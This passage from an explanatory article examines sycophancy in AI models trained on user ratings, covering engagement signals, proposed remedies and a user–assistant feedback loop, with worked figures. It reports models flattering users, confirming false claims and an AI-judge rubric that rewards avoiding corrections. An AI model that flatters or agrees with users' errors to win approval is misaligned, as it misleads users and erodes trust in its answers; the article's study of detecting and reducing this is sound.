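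Meta's heart data also predicted user behavior. Across ten versions of the chatbot that the developers hadn't trained on hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often live users gave hearts. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day reactions or messages was 10 percentage points higher, that user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8 percent higher. Thumbs-up ratings had a similar but weaker link to staying active, and thumbs-down ratings had a negative one.

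The first result shows that hearts are predictable, but not that they identify good answers. Meta's developers found the reward model poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The link with continued use is more encouraging, although people may also keep using an assistant because it flatters them. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on them and less inclined to act considerately towards others. Other experiments they cite found that such models misled beginners solving problems and made people's attitudes more extreme and overconfident. If flattery increases dependence, developers can't tell from continued use whether the assistant is helping.

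The information in a rating depends on what the user could judge. Users know whether an answer had the right tone and covered what they asked. They often don't know whether a figure was correct, and they are poor judges of praise for their own work. For an office assistant, the developers could use thumbs-down ratings to find answers worth investigating and have someone else check the facts. They would lose little by ignoring a thumbs-up on an answer that praises the user's draft.

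### Remedies and how well they work

**Penalizing agreement** is the most direct remedy. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with users' errors. In the earlier illustration, developers would count each approval of a flattering answer as seven eighths of an approval, and flattery would stay at its starting level of 10 percent. The researchers didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a score for agreement reduced sycophancy.

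The penalty needs a detector for inappropriate agreement, and training will favour whatever the detector misses. If it missed half of the flattering answers in the illustration, flattery would still pass 50 percent, but only after 22 rounds instead of 17.

**Replacing human raters with an AI judge** removes the raters' vanity, but the judge's instructions can still reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rules included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model under rules that promoted each of 20 values and, separately, under rules that promoted its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent when the rules promoted the values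 and 36.9 percent when they promoted the opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause problems. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Developers should check such rules for phrases that reward agreement, but rewriting them will probably help only modestly.

**Withholding the user's profile** when a task calls for correction is easier because it requires no retraining. The office assistant needs a lawyer's profile to choose the right contract template, but not to check whether the figures in the contract add up. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this approach based on their results with profiles, but they didn't test whether an assistant can reliably identify when to use it.

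**Changing who rates** might also help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training becomes more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer the answer that shares it. Independent raters would not systematically share the asker's mistakes, although they can hold common misconceptions too. A developer could test the conjecture fairly cheaply by having the users who asked and a second group rate the same answers, then comparing how often each group prefers an answer that repeats the user's error.

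Testing for sycophancy before release would have given OpenAI a reason to hold back the GPT-4o update. The company has since promised to run such tests and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when user trials look good. The results with simulated therapy users show that a general test isn't enough, so developers also need to sample conversations from the training data and compare how the assistant treats different kinds of user.

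### When users and assistant learn from each other

Users can learn how to word a question so that an assistant agrees with them, while the assistant learns when agreeing earns approval. Suppose an office worker asks, "Is this sales forecast realistic?" and gets a list of doubts. The next time, they write, "I've been over this forecast three times and I'm happy with it. Can you confirm it's realistic?" The assistant confirms it and gets a thumbs-up. The user has learned to sound certain, and training on that rating teaches the assistant to agree with people who do.

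Researchers have found evidence for parts of this loop, but nobody has shown the whole of it.

| Link | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wording changes how often a model agrees | 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it | requests that real users wrote |
| Users adjust their signals to get better results | the music-player experiment, and Reddit users who reworded prompts to reduce flattery | users who learn to sound certain because it wins agreement |
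| Insistent users reward agreement more | preference data show a stronger taste for agreeable answers when the user seems closed to disagreement | ratings that such users gave to answers to their own questions |
| Training teaches a model whom to please | simulated therapy users | a deployed model |

The first link could do harm even if the assistant never changed. If staff put 1,000 doubtful claims to an assistant with the average rates in the table, and sounded closed to disagreement on 200 of them, it would agree inappropriately with about 68 of those and 112 of the rest, or 180 in all. If staff then learned to sound that way on 500 of the claims, the total would rise to 241. A standard test of the assistant would show no change, because it always uses the same wording.

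Several things could weaken the loop. Many people want to know if their forecast is wrong, because they will have to defend it in a meeting. Some may also notice that the assistant praises everything and stop believing it. More forceful wording doesn't always work either. In the October 2026 experiment described earlier, emotional appeals did not increase agreement.

The office could look for the loop by keeping a copy of January's assistant. In June, it would take 200 false claims and write each one twice, once in the style of real January requests and once in the style of real June requests. It would then give both versions to both assistants and count how often each assistant agrees with the claims. The results might look like this.

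| | January's assistant | June's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| January's wording | 15% | 18% |
| June's wording | 20% | 27% |

Agreement has risen by 12 points. The new wording alone accounts for 5 points and the new assistant alone for 3. The other 4 appear only when the two are combined, as the office would expect if the assistant had adapted to the way people now write.

That pattern could still have another cause, such as a change of underlying model in April. For stronger evidence, the office could give half of its teams an assistant that keeps learning from their ratings and give the other half an assistant that doesn't, with everything else the same. If the loop is real, insistent wording should spread further among the teams whose assistant keeps learning.
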